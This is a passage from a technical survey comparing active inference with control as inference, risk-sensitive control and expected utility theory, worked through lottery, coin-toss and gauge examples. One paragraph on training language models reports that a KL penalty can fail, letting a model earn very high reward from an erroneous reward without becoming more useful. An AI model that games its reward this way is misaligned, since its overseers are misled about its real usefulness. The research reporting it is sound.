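*Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki, 2026) proves that, for a class of noisy systems, minimising Rényi divergence is equivalent to using the exponential criterion. With θ defined for rewards, the order of the divergence is α = 1 − λθ, where λ now sets how sharply the target distribution favours low costs. Control is risk-averse when α is above 1, risk-seeking when it is below 1, and risk-neutral when it equals 1, where Rényi divergence becomes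 KL divergence. The proof requires noise and control to act through the same channels, and a control penalty that matches the noise and the chosen order.

KL divergence is neutral here but favours gambles in the coin example because the targets differ. Kataoka and colleagues build their target by taking the system's behaviour without control and making its low-cost trajectories more probable. The target therefore already includes the system's natural noise, and the controller gains nothing by being noisy. In the coin example, the preference distribution depends only on the rewards, so all of the coin's uncertainty counts in its favour.

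Raising the order can overcome this advantage, but the agent refuses the coin only when the order is above about 3.2. For the observed coin, the divergence is 0.714 at order 1 and 1.148 at order 2, still below the sure 0's divergence of 1.408, which is the same at every order. The increase of 0.434 is the penalty that the exponential criterion imposes at θ = −1.

### Worst-case free energy

A modeller can also make an active inference agent cautious by adding an opponent. *Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making* (Shafiei, Jesawada and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a trained model of its environment and a radius for each combination of state and action. The radius limits the KL divergence of the true environment from the trained model. The opponent picks the environment within these limits that gives the highest free energy, and the agent chooses the policy that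 makes this maximum as small as possible. Free energy here is the expected cost plus the KL divergence from the predicted behaviour to a target.

For each action, the agent first finds the worst free energy in the set. Shafiei and colleagues reduce this search to a convex problem with a single unknown. They call the result the cost of ambiguity, using "ambiguity" as economists do, to mean doubt about the model. The agent then applies a softmax that makes actions with a higher cost less likely. As the radius grows, the agent relies less on its trained model. The paper shows that an agent with this kind of doubt can never outperform one that knows its environment.

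Applying this method to the observed coin reverses the agent's choice. With a radius of 0.328 nats, the worst coin in the set loses 88.1% of the time and has a KL divergence of 1.804 from the preferences. The sure 0 still has a lower divergence of 1.408, so the agent takes it. The choice changes at a radius of about 0.154 nats, where the worst coin loses 77% of the time.

Shafiei and colleagues tested the robust method on wheeled robots that had to reach a destination without hitting obstacles. They added a bias to the position data from which the robots learned their model. Robots that used the robust method reached the goal in every experiment. Robots that minimised free energy without allowing for errors in the model hit obstacles, except when the shortest path was clear. The comparison shows that minimising free energy does not by itself protect an agent from a wrong model. It is weaker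 evidence of how large the advantage would be in ordinary use, because the researchers introduced the error themselves.

Two 2026 papers extend the method. *Learning-Based Robust Control*, by Jesawada, Russo and colleagues, uses it in a robot that learns the dynamics and rewards of its environment. Shafiei and colleagues treat the target behaviour, rather than the environment, as uncertain. The agent then prepares for the worst version of its target, which makes the inner problem non-convex and harder to solve. They demonstrate an algorithm for this problem on a simulated pendulum that has to swing upright.

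## How does active inference differ from other inference-based control?

Active inference is one of several theories in which an agent chooses actions by Bayesian inference. Most of the others belong to control as inference, a family of methods from machine learning and control engineering. In these methods, the agent assumes that it has succeeded and infers which actions it probably took. A naive version makes the agent take reckless gambles, and researchers have tried several ways to prevent this.

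### Conditioning on success

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, adds a success variable to each time step of an MDP. The variable is either true or false, and the probability that it is true is

P(success | s, a) = exp(reward)

A probability cannot exceed 1, so no reward can be above zero. One can always subtract a constant from every reward to ensure this, and the subtraction does not change which actions look best. Conditioning on success at every step gives

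P(trajectory | success) ∝ P(trajectory) × exp(total reward)

If the result of every action is certain, the trajectory with the highest reward is also the most probable one. To choose its next action, the agent adds up the probabilities of all the trajectories that begin with each possible action.

The agent can work backwards from the last step, calculating the probability that all the remaining steps succeed from each state, instead of listing the trajectories. The logarithm of this probability serves as the value in the Bellman equation, except that a soft maximum, log Σ exp(value), replaces the ordinary one. For two actions with values 2 and 1, the soft maximum is 2.31. For values 20 and 10 it is 20.00005, much closer to the ordinary maximum. Levine points out that this reduces to the ordinary reward problem as the rewards become infinitely large, just as an active inference agent in an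 MDP maximises reward as β goes to infinity.

### The lottery ticket

Problems arise when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent can choose between a ticket that pays 10 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, and a guaranteed 2. The expected rewards are 1 and 2, so an agent that maximises expected reward takes the guaranteed 2.

Subtracting 10 from every reward gives a success probability of 1 for a winning ticket, 0.00005 for a losing ticket and 0.0003 for the sure 2. Before the draw, the ticket therefore has a success probability of about 0.1, 298 times that of the sure 2. If the agent initially considers both actions equally likely, it buys the ticket with probability 99.7%.

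In the original units, the agent compares log E[exp(reward)], which is 7.70 for the ticket and 2 for the alternative. This is the exponential criterion with θ = 1, so the agent is risk-seeking. Levine explains that one very good outcome can dominate the calculation even when very bad outcomes are more likely.

The agent is optimistic because conditioning on success changes its beliefs about the draw as well as about its own action. Given that it bought the ticket and succeeded, it puts the chance that the ticket won at 99.96%, so it evaluates the ticket as though buying it almost guaranteed a win.

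### Keeping the odds fixed

Levine's remedy is to approximate the posterior with a distribution whose transition probabilities must equal those of the model. As Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) explain in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, the agent then believes that it can affect the world only through its actions. Finding the best approximation amounts to maximising

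E[total reward] + expected entropy of the actions

This is maximum entropy reinforcement learning. The agent now values the ticket at 1, but it takes the sure 2 only 73% of the time because the objective penalises predictable actions. Multiplying the rewards by 10 would raise that to 99.995%.

Random actions can help a learner explore, and according to Millidge and colleagues, they also make some algorithms more stable. But this randomness does not depend on what the agent has left to learn. The agent in the example buys the ticket 27% of the time even though it knows the odds exactly. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) reinterprets the K-learning algorithm as a modified form of control as inference that handles statistical uncertainty properly, and relates it to Thompson sampling.

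### When an agent can change the odds

The score of 7.70 is correct for an agent that can change the probabilities of the draw but is penalised for doing so. In the linearly solvable problems that Emanuel Todorov introduced in 2006, the agent chooses the probabilities of the next state directly. Its penalty is the KL divergence from those probabilities to the passive dynamics, which describe what would happen if it did nothing.

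If the passive chance of winning is 0.1, the agent does best by raising it to 0.9996. Its expected reward is then 9.996, and subtracting the KL divergence of 2.298 leaves 7.70. A naive ticket buyer makes the same calculation but cannot change the odds.

These problems are called linearly solvable because of the equation for a state's desirability z, the exponential of its value:

z(s) = exp(reward) × Σ P(s′ | s) z(s′)

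Here P(s′ | s) is the passive dynamics. The equation contains no maximum over actions, so one can solve it with linear algebra. In 2005, Bert Kappen developed path integral control, a related method for continuous systems. Van den Broek and colleagues later made it risk-sensitive.

Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, describe all these methods as minimising the KL divergence from the agent's behaviour to a target. The methods differ in what the target contains besides reward:

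| Method | Target proportional to | What the agent does besides seeking reward |
|---|---|---|
| KL control, as Hafner and colleagues define it | exp(reward) | Seeks varied outcomes |
| Todorov's KL-regularised control | exp(reward) × passive dynamics | Stays close to the passive dynamics |
| Maximum entropy reinforcement learning | exp(reward) × environment's dynamics × action prior | Keeps its actions close to the prior |
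| Expected reward | exp(reward) × dynamics under the agent's own policy | Nothing |

The last row shows that calling something divergence minimisation can mean little. The target in that row changes whenever the agent's policy changes, so the entropy terms cancel. Hafner and colleagues themselves note that one can describe any settled system as minimising divergence by taking its actual behaviour as the target.

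The same mathematics applies to training language models. Developers often reward a model for good replies and penalise it for its KL divergence from the original model. Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley argued in 2022 that this is better seen as Bayesian inference than as reinforcement learning, because the best model is a posterior proportional to the original model × exp(reward / penalty weight). Suppose the original model gives replies A and B with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and B's reward is higher by 2. With a penalty weight of 1, the target gives B a probability of 45%, whereas a pure reward maximiser would always give B. The lottery problem does not arise, because adding a chosen word to a text always produces the same text. In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues used the same target in Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on human preferences without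 a separate reward model. Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed in 2024 that the penalty can fail if the reward occasionally contains very large errors. A model can then earn a very high reward while staying close to the original and becoming no more useful.

### Counting only the actions the agent would take

Ordinary inference also errs by counting wrong later actions along with right ones when it scores an action. In the earlier two-step example, action a earns 1 if the agent follows it with the right move and nothing otherwise, while action b earns 0.6 regardless. Marginal inference, which adds up all the trajectories, scores a at log(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.313 and b at log(2 × e^0.6) = 1.293, so it chooses a only 50.5% of the time.

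*What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) corrects this by replacing the sum over later actions with the best policy, so action a scores 1 and b scores 0.6. In the variational version, common types of inference optimise the same reward and dynamics terms and differ only in how much entropy they add. Planning leaves out the entropy of the actions. Another type, marginal MAP inference, finds the best fixed sequence of actions, which is a form of open-loop planning.

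The planning correction alone does not solve the lottery problem. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues maximise the exponential criterion with θ above zero, so at θ = 1 their agent still values the ticket at 7.70 and buys it. The agent takes the sure 2 only when θ is below about 0.15. As θ approaches zero, their method maximises expected reward exactly.

In tests on 5,000 small random problems whose states had several parts, an approximate version of the method chose better actions than the other types of inference, even exact ones, when the results of actions were very unpredictable. When results were nearly certain, exact marginal MAP inference did better. In another test, the agent could give up some reward to make its surroundings require fewer reactions. The planner based on marginal MAP did this because it could not plan to react, and it earned 0.33. The corrected planner kept its ability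 to react and earned 1.

### A success variable or a biased model

Millidge and colleagues find that control as inference and active inference differ mainly in how they represent value. Control as inference keeps an accurate model of the world and adds a success variable to it. Active inference biases the model itself towards rewarding observations, without adding a variable. They also show that, in an MDP, moving the bias to the probability of each observation given the state reproduces control as inference exactly.

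On their account, active inference seeks information about hidden states, while control as inference explores only by acting at random. They also find that control as inference for POMDPs penalises ambiguity, and say that active inference does not. However, expected free energy (G) also penalises ambiguity, so the contrast is smaller than they suggest. For a fixed plan, the two objectives differ only by the entropy of the predicted observations, which counts as a benefit in G.

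Under this version of control as inference, the informative gauge A scores 0.916 + 0.325 = 1.241 and the broken gauge B scores 0.639 + 0.611 = 1.250. Lower is better, so the operator would still read gauge A, but the margin is only 0.009 nats, compared with 0.091 when she minimises G.

Researchers disagree about whether active inference is a form of control as inference, partly because both names cover several methods. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) classifies one 2018 version of active inference as a special case of control as inference, but finds that other versions treat the desired distribution differently. *Active Inference or Control as Inference?* (2020) derives a formulation equivalent to active inference from control with partial observations. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) calls active inference a form of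 control as inference.

### Matching a whole distribution

Hafner and colleagues propose that perception and action minimise a single objective, the KL divergence from the actual distribution of inputs and hidden variables to a target distribution. Perception does this by changing the agent's beliefs, and action does it by changing the agent's future inputs. The choice of hidden variables determines how the agent explores. Including unknown states or model parameters adds an information gain term, while including actions can add a term for how much the agent influences its surroundings. The paper reports no experiments.

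This joint divergence has the same form as the free energy of the expected future, which Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley proposed as a replacement for G. *Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) shows that the joint divergence is never lower than the KL divergence between predicted and preferred observations alone, so minimising it is a reasonable way to bring observations closer to the agent's preferences.

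The operator reads the broken gauge B under this objective, so the objective does not guarantee that an agent will seek information. For gauge A, it subtracts the information gain of 0.368 nats from a larger term, 0.591, which measures how far the readings in each condition of the pump are from the preferred readings. That term is large because an accurate gauge nearly always shows red when the pump is faulty.

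| Objective, lower being better | Gauge A | Gauge B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative expected log preference | 0.916 | 0.639 | B |
| Control as inference, with ambiguity | 1.241 | 1.250 | A |
| Expected free energy | 0.548 | 0.639 | A |
| Joint divergence | 0.223 | 0.028 | B |

Hafner and colleagues' agent matches a distribution, whereas they say an active inference agent seeks the most probable inputs. However, the formula they call expected free energy is what Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley call the free energy of the future, which corresponds to the first row of the table. The contrast is correct for that quantity, but G favours varied observations when they reveal a hidden state.

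### The entropy terms that make active inference

Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, set out exactly what one must add to ordinary inference to obtain planning with G. They start from the variational free energy of a model that includes preferences and unknown parameters, such as the layout of a maze. Each objective adds entropy terms to this free energy, summed over time steps:

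| Objective | Entropy terms added |
|---|---|
| Marginal inference | None |
| Reward planning | + H(action given previous state) |
| Risk-minimising planning | The term for reward planning, − H(next state given state and action) |
| Planning with expected free energy | The terms for risk-minimising planning, + 2H(observation given state and parameters) − H(observation given state) |

Marginal inference favours random actions. Penalising the entropy of the actions cancels this preference and leaves expected reward as the objective. Rewarding the entropy of the next state favours unpredictable results and turns the objective into the risk term. If the odds of the lottery are fixed, the ticket is worth 1 under reward planning and 1.325 under risk-minimising planning, so the guaranteed 2 is the better choice under both.

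The observation terms combine a penalty for ambiguity with a reward for novelty, which is the information gained about the unknown parameters. Suppose a rock is equally likely to be good or bad and a sensor identifies it with 85% accuracy. Ambiguity is 0.423 nats and novelty is 0.270, so using the sensor has a net penalty of 0.152 compared with an observation that the agent could predict with certainty. With 95% accuracy, ambiguity falls to 0.199 and novelty rises to 0.495, for a net reward of 0.296. Novelty exceeds ambiguity when the sensor's accuracy is above about 89%.

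The derivation builds on the epistemic priors that yield closed-loop plans from variational inference. Each prior is the exponential of an entropy or an information gain, so its logarithm adds entropy terms to the free energy. Nuijten and colleagues prove that the priors supply all the terms in the last row except the entropy of the actions, which comes from the planning correction. Without that correction, G appears in the objective, but the agent does not yet choose a policy.

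They also overstate how well the planning correction prevents plans that depend on lucky outcomes, as the lottery shows. In their formulas, the agent's beliefs about transitions can differ from its model. With that freedom, the ticket is worth 7.70 under reward planning and 7.74 under risk-minimising planning, so both agents buy it. The simpler expected-reward interpretation holds if the transitions are fixed or certain.

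The theory has changed quickly. In Nuijten and Lukashchuk (2025), *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference*, the formula for active inference had neither the planning correction nor a novelty term. The title's claim is true of both versions, but only because "variational inference" here includes objectives with any entropy terms the researcher adds. The choice of those terms distinguishes active inference, and the proof does not show that an agent ought to choose them.

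### Three grid worlds

Nuijten and colleagues tested the objectives in three small worlds where the agent did not know the layout or contents:

- In Frozen Lake, the agent must avoid holes using sensors that are less reliable at a distance. A scan costs one step and then makes all later readings almost certain.
- In RockSample, three rocks on a four-by-four grid may be good or bad. The agent can check a rock with a noisy sensor, sample it for a reward or penalty, or leave for a fixed reward.
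- In Wumpus World, the agent looks for gold while avoiding a pit and a monster. A scan sharpens its clues for one step, but even a clear clue doesn't reveal which neighbouring square is dangerous.

They also included their earlier method, which recalculates the epistemic priors between rounds of inference and leaves out novelty. Each method had 1,000 episodes in each world:

| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, mean reward | Wumpus World, success |
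|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal inference | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Reward planning | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| Risk-minimising planning | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier method, without novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| Planning with expected free energy | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

In Frozen Lake, penalising ambiguity is enough to make the agent scan, because a scan permanently improves its readings. The two methods that include this penalty are statistically indistinguishable. In RockSample, a check affects only one reading, so its value lies in what the agent learns about the rock. Only the agent that valued novelty checked any rocks, and it collected 98.7% of the good ones, while the others walked straight to the exit.

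The planning correction made a small difference in Wumpus World and no clear difference elsewhere. But every method except marginal inference included it, and no method had the epistemic terms without the correction. The experiments therefore show that the observation terms matter when the planning correction is present, but they don't test the claim that an agent needs both.

They also don't show that a reward maximiser would ignore the rocks. Nuijten and colleagues explain that sampling an unchecked rock has a negative expected reward, so without novelty a check has no value and leaving is best. This is true of their planners, which hold beliefs about the unknown parameters fixed while planning and let later actions depend only on the predicted state. Such a planner cannot represent "check the rock, then sample it if it looks good". A closed-loop planner that tracked its future beliefs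 could represent this plan. As in the T-maze, the epistemic term makes up for something the planner leaves out.

The full method also lacks the usual convergence guarantees for this type of inference, because some of its entropy terms have opposing effects. Nuijten and colleagues had to slow down the updates by an amount they tuned by hand for each world. They usually reached a stable solution within 150 rounds, but only in worlds with small, discrete sets of states where they could calculate every local probability exactly.

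## Is expected utility theory a special case of active inference?

Advocates of active inference often present it as the general theory from which the others follow. In *Sophisticated Inference*, Friston and colleagues write that one can derive "most (and, arguably, all)" normative schemes for optimising behaviour from it as special cases. Da Costa (2023), in *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, similarly recovers objectives used in economics, machine learning and psychology, and suggests that a single framework could unify these theories. Kuhn points out that this would matter a great deal to economists, who judge policies by adding up the welfare of people assumed to maximise expected utility. If the claim were true, that assumption might describe only a small part of good decision making.

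### What deleting a term proves

The argument starts from the full formula for expected free energy (G) and removes parts of it. Removing preferences leaves only information gain, which is the objective of optimal experimental design. Keeping preferences but removing ambiguity leaves the risk term. Removing the epistemic value as well leaves the pragmatic value, Σ Q(o) log C(o), which is expected utility with the log of the preference distribution C as the utility function.

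The algebra is correct, but it relates the formulas rather than the agents' choices. An agent that minimises G acts on the whole formula, so it need not maximise expected utility, just as a firm that maximises profit (revenue minus costs) does not, in general, maximise revenue. Showing that active inference agents include expected utility maximisers requires finding, for any utility function and any set of options, a preference distribution for which minimising the complete G leads to the same choices.

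Friston and colleagues say that the special cases arise when one ignores some kind of uncertainty. Without uncertainty about hidden states, they write, active inference reduces to optimal control and reinforcement learning. But an agent in an MDP already sees the state, and its G is the KL divergence from predicted to preferred states, which still favours unpredictable results. The complete G does rank options by expected utility under any of these conditions:

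- Every action has a certain result. This leaves no gambles to rank.
- The modeller treats the result of each gamble as observation noise and gives the agent preferences over observations. The epistemic value is then zero. This works for a single decision, but a result that affects later decisions has to be part of the state.
- The modeller describes the outcomes so that all options are equally unpredictable, as Wentworth did with the coin and the die.
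- The inverse temperature β goes to infinity.

The last condition is the best support for the claim. Active inference agrees with reward maximisation in the limit of sharp preferences, and physicists call Newton's mechanics a special case of relativity because the two agree in the limit of low speeds. At any finite β, however, an active inference agent can make choices about visible outcomes that no expected utility maximiser would make.

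### A preference for tossing a coin

Suppose an agent can see which of two outcomes, x and y, has occurred, and its preference distribution gives each a probability of 0.5. Getting x for certain has a G of log 2, or 0.693, and so does getting y for certain. Tossing a fair coin between them has a G of 0, because the predicted distribution matches the preference distribution exactly. The agent therefore strictly prefers the coin toss to getting x for certain or getting y for certain.

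This violates the independence axiom. The agent is indifferent between x and y, so the axiom requires it to remain indifferent when each is mixed half and half with y. But mixing x with y gives the coin toss, which scores 0, while mixing y with y gives y for certain, which scores 0.693.

The violation also occurs without an exact tie. Suppose the agent's preference distribution gives x probability 0.55 and y probability 0.45. G is then 0.598 for x, 0.799 for y and 0.005 for the coin, so the agent prefers x to y. Mixing each option half and half with x leaves x unchanged and turns y into the coin. The agent prefers the coin to x, so its preference has reversed.

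The other three axioms hold, at least if every outcome has a nonzero preferred probability. G gives each lottery a number, so the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. G also changes smoothly as one lottery replaces another in a mixture, which is enough for continuity.

In general, the agent's favourite lottery is its own preference distribution. An expected utility maximiser, by contrast, never ranks a mixture above the best outcome in it, because the mixture's expected utility is an average. Raising β shrinks the difference but doesn't remove it. The favourite lottery of an agent that prefers x to y by 999 to 1 still gives y one time in a thousand, although getting x for certain scores only 0.001 worse.

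One response is to give up the axioms as the foundation for a theory of choice. Henriksen (2020), in *Variational Free Energy and Economics Optimizing With Biases and Bounded Rationality*, proposes doing this by treating utility as part of an agent's beliefs. He attributes failures of the axioms to context, since the best action depends on what the agent believes at the time. But an expected utility maximiser's best action also depends on its beliefs, and it still satisfies the axioms. In the coin example, the agent's beliefs about x, y and the coin don't change, and it violates independence because its score includes the entropy of the outcome.

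### After the coin has landed

An agent that prefers the coin toss to either outcome might want another toss once it sees the result. Suppose the agent holds a ticket for prize x and will collect its prize after two days. Each day it can keep its ticket or toss a fair coin to decide whether its next ticket is for x or y. It likes the two tickets equally. Tossing adds nothing to G on the first day and 0.1 on the second.

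An agent that uses the standard scheme compares fixed sequences of actions. "Toss, then keep" has a G of 0, because the agent predicts even odds for both days. "Toss, then toss" has a G of 0.1. The agent therefore plans to toss once and keep the resulting ticket. Once the coin has landed, the agent knows which ticket it has, so keeping it has a G of 0.693 and another toss has a G of 0.1. The agent therefore tosses again, contrary to its original plan.

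Sophisticated inference removes the inconsistency. In Friston and colleagues' recursion, the agent scores the second day separately for each result of the first, so it foresees that it will want another toss and plans for it from the start. But it still pays for a toss between two prizes that it likes equally, which an expected utility maximiser would never do.

A preference for tossing a coin can be reasonable. The economist Mark Machina gave the example of a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather toss a coin than simply give the treat to either child. After the toss, she gives the winner the treat and does not want to toss again, because both children have had a fair chance. Her choice depends on what has already happened, whereas the agent with the tickets considers only what it can still predict. A modeller could give the agent the mother's preferences by including in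 the state whether a fair toss has taken place.

### Active inference as a convex MDP

*Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf, July 2026) gives a more general account of how G differs from expected reward. It describes a policy by the probability q_t(s, a) that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t. Every policy determines these probabilities, and dividing q_t(s, a) by the probability of being in s recovers the policy. Expected total reward is the sum of each probability times its reward, so it is linear in the probabilities.

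For a fixed model and policies that respond to the current state, Milosevic and colleagues show that

G = Σ q_t(s, a) ℓ(s, a) − Σ H[states at step t] + constant

Here ℓ(s, a) is the average negative log preference for what follows action a in state s. The term containing ℓ is linear, like a reward with its sign reversed. The second sum is the entropy of the states the agent visits at each step after the first, and it makes the objective convex. Problems with this kind of convex objective are called convex MDPs, and ordinary reward problems are the convex MDPs whose objective is linear. In these forms, active inference and reinforcement learning are therefore both special cases of convex MDPs.

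The result is limited in POMDPs, because the agent plans as though it will see the hidden state but then acts on its estimate of that state. Its plan responds to events but, unlike sophisticated inference, doesn't account for what the agent will and won't know later.

A fixed reward cannot replace this objective, for the same reason that no fixed reward for each colour could make the operator aim for green exactly 80% of the time. If an agent likes x and y equally and goes to x with probability p, G is lowest when p is 0.5. Expected reward is linear in p, so it cannot have a unique maximum there.

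This argument does not apply to every form of active inference. In the recursive scheme for an MDP, the KL divergence at each step depends only on the current state and the action, so its negative can be used as an ordinary reward. In the ticket example, this reward is −0.693 for keeping a ticket and 0 for a free toss. Milosevic and colleagues' objective also favours variety that comes from earlier events and the agent's own random choices, and this variety depends on the whole policy.

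Reinforcement learning methods can still solve the problem if the reward changes along with the policy. Milosevic and colleagues' algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It calculates how often the current policy visits each state at each step.
2. It gives each state a reward equal to its log preference minus the log of that visiting probability, so rarely visited states earn a bonus. (A constant of −1 makes no difference.)
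3. It works backwards from the last step to find the value of each action under this temporary reward, with a penalty for departing from the current policy.
4. It multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η × value), where η is the step size, and rescales the results to add up to one.

Suppose the current policy goes to x 90% of the time. The temporary reward for y is then higher than that for x by log 9, or about 2.197. An ordinary reward maximiser would switch completely to y, then back to x once the rewards were recalculated. With a step size of 0.5, the algorithm instead lowers the probability of x to 75%, then 63%, then 57%, and so on towards 50%.

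Milosevic and colleagues prove that the gap between G and its minimum over all policies shrinks at least as fast as 1/K, where K is the number of rounds. The step size that guarantees this shrinks with the square of the planning horizon, but they say that larger steps work in practice. On a five-by-five grid, their method reached a lower G than entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, which is unsurprising because the reinforcement learner was not optimising G. The reinforcement learner headed straight for the goal, while the active inference agent stayed spread out across the grid.

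They also consider an agent that relearns its model from the data its policy produces, so the dynamics and rewards it plans with change whenever its behaviour changes. If these changes are smooth enough, there is at least one policy that the agent would keep after relearning. It is still an open question whether the agent ever reaches such a policy.

### What a fixed reward can express

The reward hypothesis is a similar claim of generality for reinforcement learning. It holds that "any goal or purpose", in the wording Sajid and colleagues quote, amounts to maximising expected total reward. In 2021, David Abel and colleagues tested a precise version of this for three kinds of task: separating acceptable policies from unacceptable ones, putting policies in a desired order, and putting trajectories in a desired order. They proved that each kind includes tasks that cannot be expressed by any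 reward that depends only on the current state and action.

Suppose the operator services two pumps on alternate days and can use lubricant A or B. Either is fine as long as she uses the same one for both pumps. Whatever reward she gets for each pairing of pump and lubricant, the total for "A in both" plus the total for "B in both" equals the total for "A then B" plus the total for "B then A". So the two acceptable policies cannot both score higher than the two unacceptable ones.

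Active inference has the same difficulty here. The results of all four policies are certain, so the entropy terms are zero and G adds up in the same way as reward. Both frameworks can express the goal if the state also records which lubricant she used last. The entropy term lets active inference express some goals that a fixed reward cannot, such as visiting two states equally often, but it does not let preference distributions express every goal.

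In 2023 Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate reached similar negative results for goals that combine several objectives, goals that are sensitive to risk, and goals that concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. Tom Zahavy and colleagues had shown in 2021 that convex MDPs can be solved as a game in which one player learns a policy and the other keeps changing the reward. Reinforcement learning algorithms can therefore achieve some goals that no single reward can express.

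### Rewards that depend on beliefs

One can also argue the reverse, that active inference is a special case of expected utility theory. A ρ-POMDP is a POMDP whose rewards can also depend on the agent's beliefs. *Measurement Simplification in ρ-POMDP with Performance Guarantees* (2023), a paper from outside the active inference literature, defines the reward as a state-dependent term plus a belief-dependent term, and gives information gain as one possible choice for the belief-dependent term.

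Cooper and Velasquez choose information gain. To prove that the resulting agent minimises a recursive form of G, they reverse the sign of G, which turns the recursion for sophisticated inference into a Bellman equation. The proof assumes that gathering information leaves the hidden state unchanged, so it covers a CT scan but not a biopsy, which removes some of the tissue it tests.

The restriction matters less if the only question is which theory contains the other. In sophisticated inference, the risk and ambiguity terms at each step depend only on the agent's current belief and its action. One can therefore treat the negative of their sum as a reward in any POMDP, whether or not observations disturb the hidden state. If later actions also minimise G, sophisticated inference is reinforcement learning with a particular belief-dependent reward.

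This inclusion is as good as the original one by the standard of deleting terms, because setting the belief-dependent part of the reward to zero gives an ordinary POMDP. It is better by the standard of comparing agents, because it keeps all of G. But we learn little from it about reinforcement learning as people usually practise it. If rewards can depend on beliefs in any way, the framework also includes agents that give something up to avoid information, so it rules out very little until someone specifies the reward.

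### Expected utility with a cost for deliberation

Kuhn looks for common ground in information-theoretic bounded rationality, a theory that Pedro Ortega, Daniel Braun and others developed. In this theory, an agent maximises expected utility but pays for the thinking it has to do. It starts with a default distribution P over states and moves to a new distribution Q. The KL divergence from Q to P measures how much it has deliberated. The agent maximises

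F = Σ Q(s | a) [U(s) − (1/β) log(Q(s | a) / P(s | a))]

A high β makes deliberation cheap. If the agent could choose Q freely, the best choice would be a distribution P* proportional to P × exp(β × utility). Kuhn adopts P* as the agent's preference distribution. Substituting it into the formula gives

F = −(1/β) D_KL[Q ‖ P*] + (1/β) log Z

where Z makes the probabilities in P* add up to one. If the last term is the same for all actions, maximising F amounts to minimising the KL divergence from predicted to preferred states. In an MDP, that is exactly what an active inference agent does.

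The match requires that P*, like the preferences in active inference, not depend on the action. Kuhn states this assumption but does not examine it. The assumption holds if the agent has the same default P whatever it does, for example one that gives every state the same probability. If P describes what each action would normally lead to, Z differs between actions and cannot be ignored. The term (1/β) log Z is then the exponential criterion with θ equal to β, the criterion that made the naive agent buy the lottery ticket.

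With a uniform default, the bridge can explain the preference for tossing a coin. The coin's even odds match the default, so tossing it takes no deliberation, while making x certain takes 0.693 nats. This explanation is plausible when control takes effort, as it does for someone trying to hold a camera still, but less plausible when the agent could simply accept x.

In a POMDP, the bounded agent minimises the joint divergence from predicted to preferred states and observations. Kuhn shows that this equals G minus ambiguity. This difference made the operator read the broken gauge B instead of gauge A.

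Kuhn concludes that active inference includes simple reward seeking, but does not include expected utility theory as economists use it unless each agent can have its own utility function, as the cautious paraglider would need. Any modeller who treats preferences as an assumption can give each agent such a function.

### Can some prior justify any choice?

Researchers sometimes cite the complete class theorem as a reason to treat utilities and prior beliefs as the same thing. Henriksen takes the theorem to mean that, for any loss function and decision, some prior makes the decision optimal. He infers that equating losses and priors can resolve the "duality" between them.

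This leaves out an important condition, which is that the theorem, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1940s, covers only admissible decision rules. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every state of the world and better in some. Under certain technical conditions, every admissible rule is optimal for some prior, or is a limit of rules that are.

Suppose an operator repairs the pump when the warning light is off and runs it when the light is on. The light is right 80% of the time, whether the pump is sound or faulty, so she makes the wrong decision 80% of the time in both cases. Doing the opposite would reduce this to 20%. If wrong decisions are worse than right ones in both cases, no prior about the pump can make her rule optimal. One could still rationalise it by supposing that she prefers mistakes or misunderstands the light, but that changes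 the losses or the model as well as the prior.

Even when behaviour is sensible, we cannot infer the prior and the losses separately from choices in a single problem. Suppose one operator thinks a fault has a 50% chance before she looks at the light, and minds a missed fault as much as a needless repair. Another thinks a fault has a 10% chance but minds a missed fault nine times as much as a needless repair. Both repair the pump when the light is on and run it when the light is off. They would also agree for any other signal, because the prior and the losses affect their decisions only through the product of the prior odds and the ratio of the losses, which is the same for both.

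Beliefs and losses are still distinct. If someone offered the operators a side bet that the pump was faulty, the first would accept even odds, while the second would want nine to one. They would also make different predictions about the light. Observing people in several problems with different stakes can therefore separate what they believe from what they want.

Henriksen accepts that many statements derived from the theorem are unfalsifiable, and mainly uses the theorem to question whether economists should call people's choices irrational. In their 2020 synthesis, Da Costa and colleagues claim just as broadly that any physical system that reaches a steady state "will appear to behave in a Bayes optimal fashion". The loss function again comes from what the system tends to do.

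Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, compare the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics. They say that neither can be falsified as mathematics, but that a specific model of an agent can. This is a reasonable defence of using the principle to build models, but it weakens the claim that active inference includes expected utility theory. If a theorist may choose the prior, the preferences and the description of the outcomes after seeing what someone does, active inference can accommodate almost any expected utility maximiser. Expected utility theory can accommodate an active inference agent in the same way, by counting "x after a coin toss" as a different outcome from "x".

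The theories make different predictions once these choices are fixed in advance. Suppose someone is indifferent between two visible prizes, and a researcher has estimated β from her other decisions. If she minimises G, she should sacrifice up to 0.693/β units of utility to let a coin decide which prize she gets, whereas she should sacrifice nothing if she maximises expected utility over the prizes.

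## How do the agents compare in simulated tasks?

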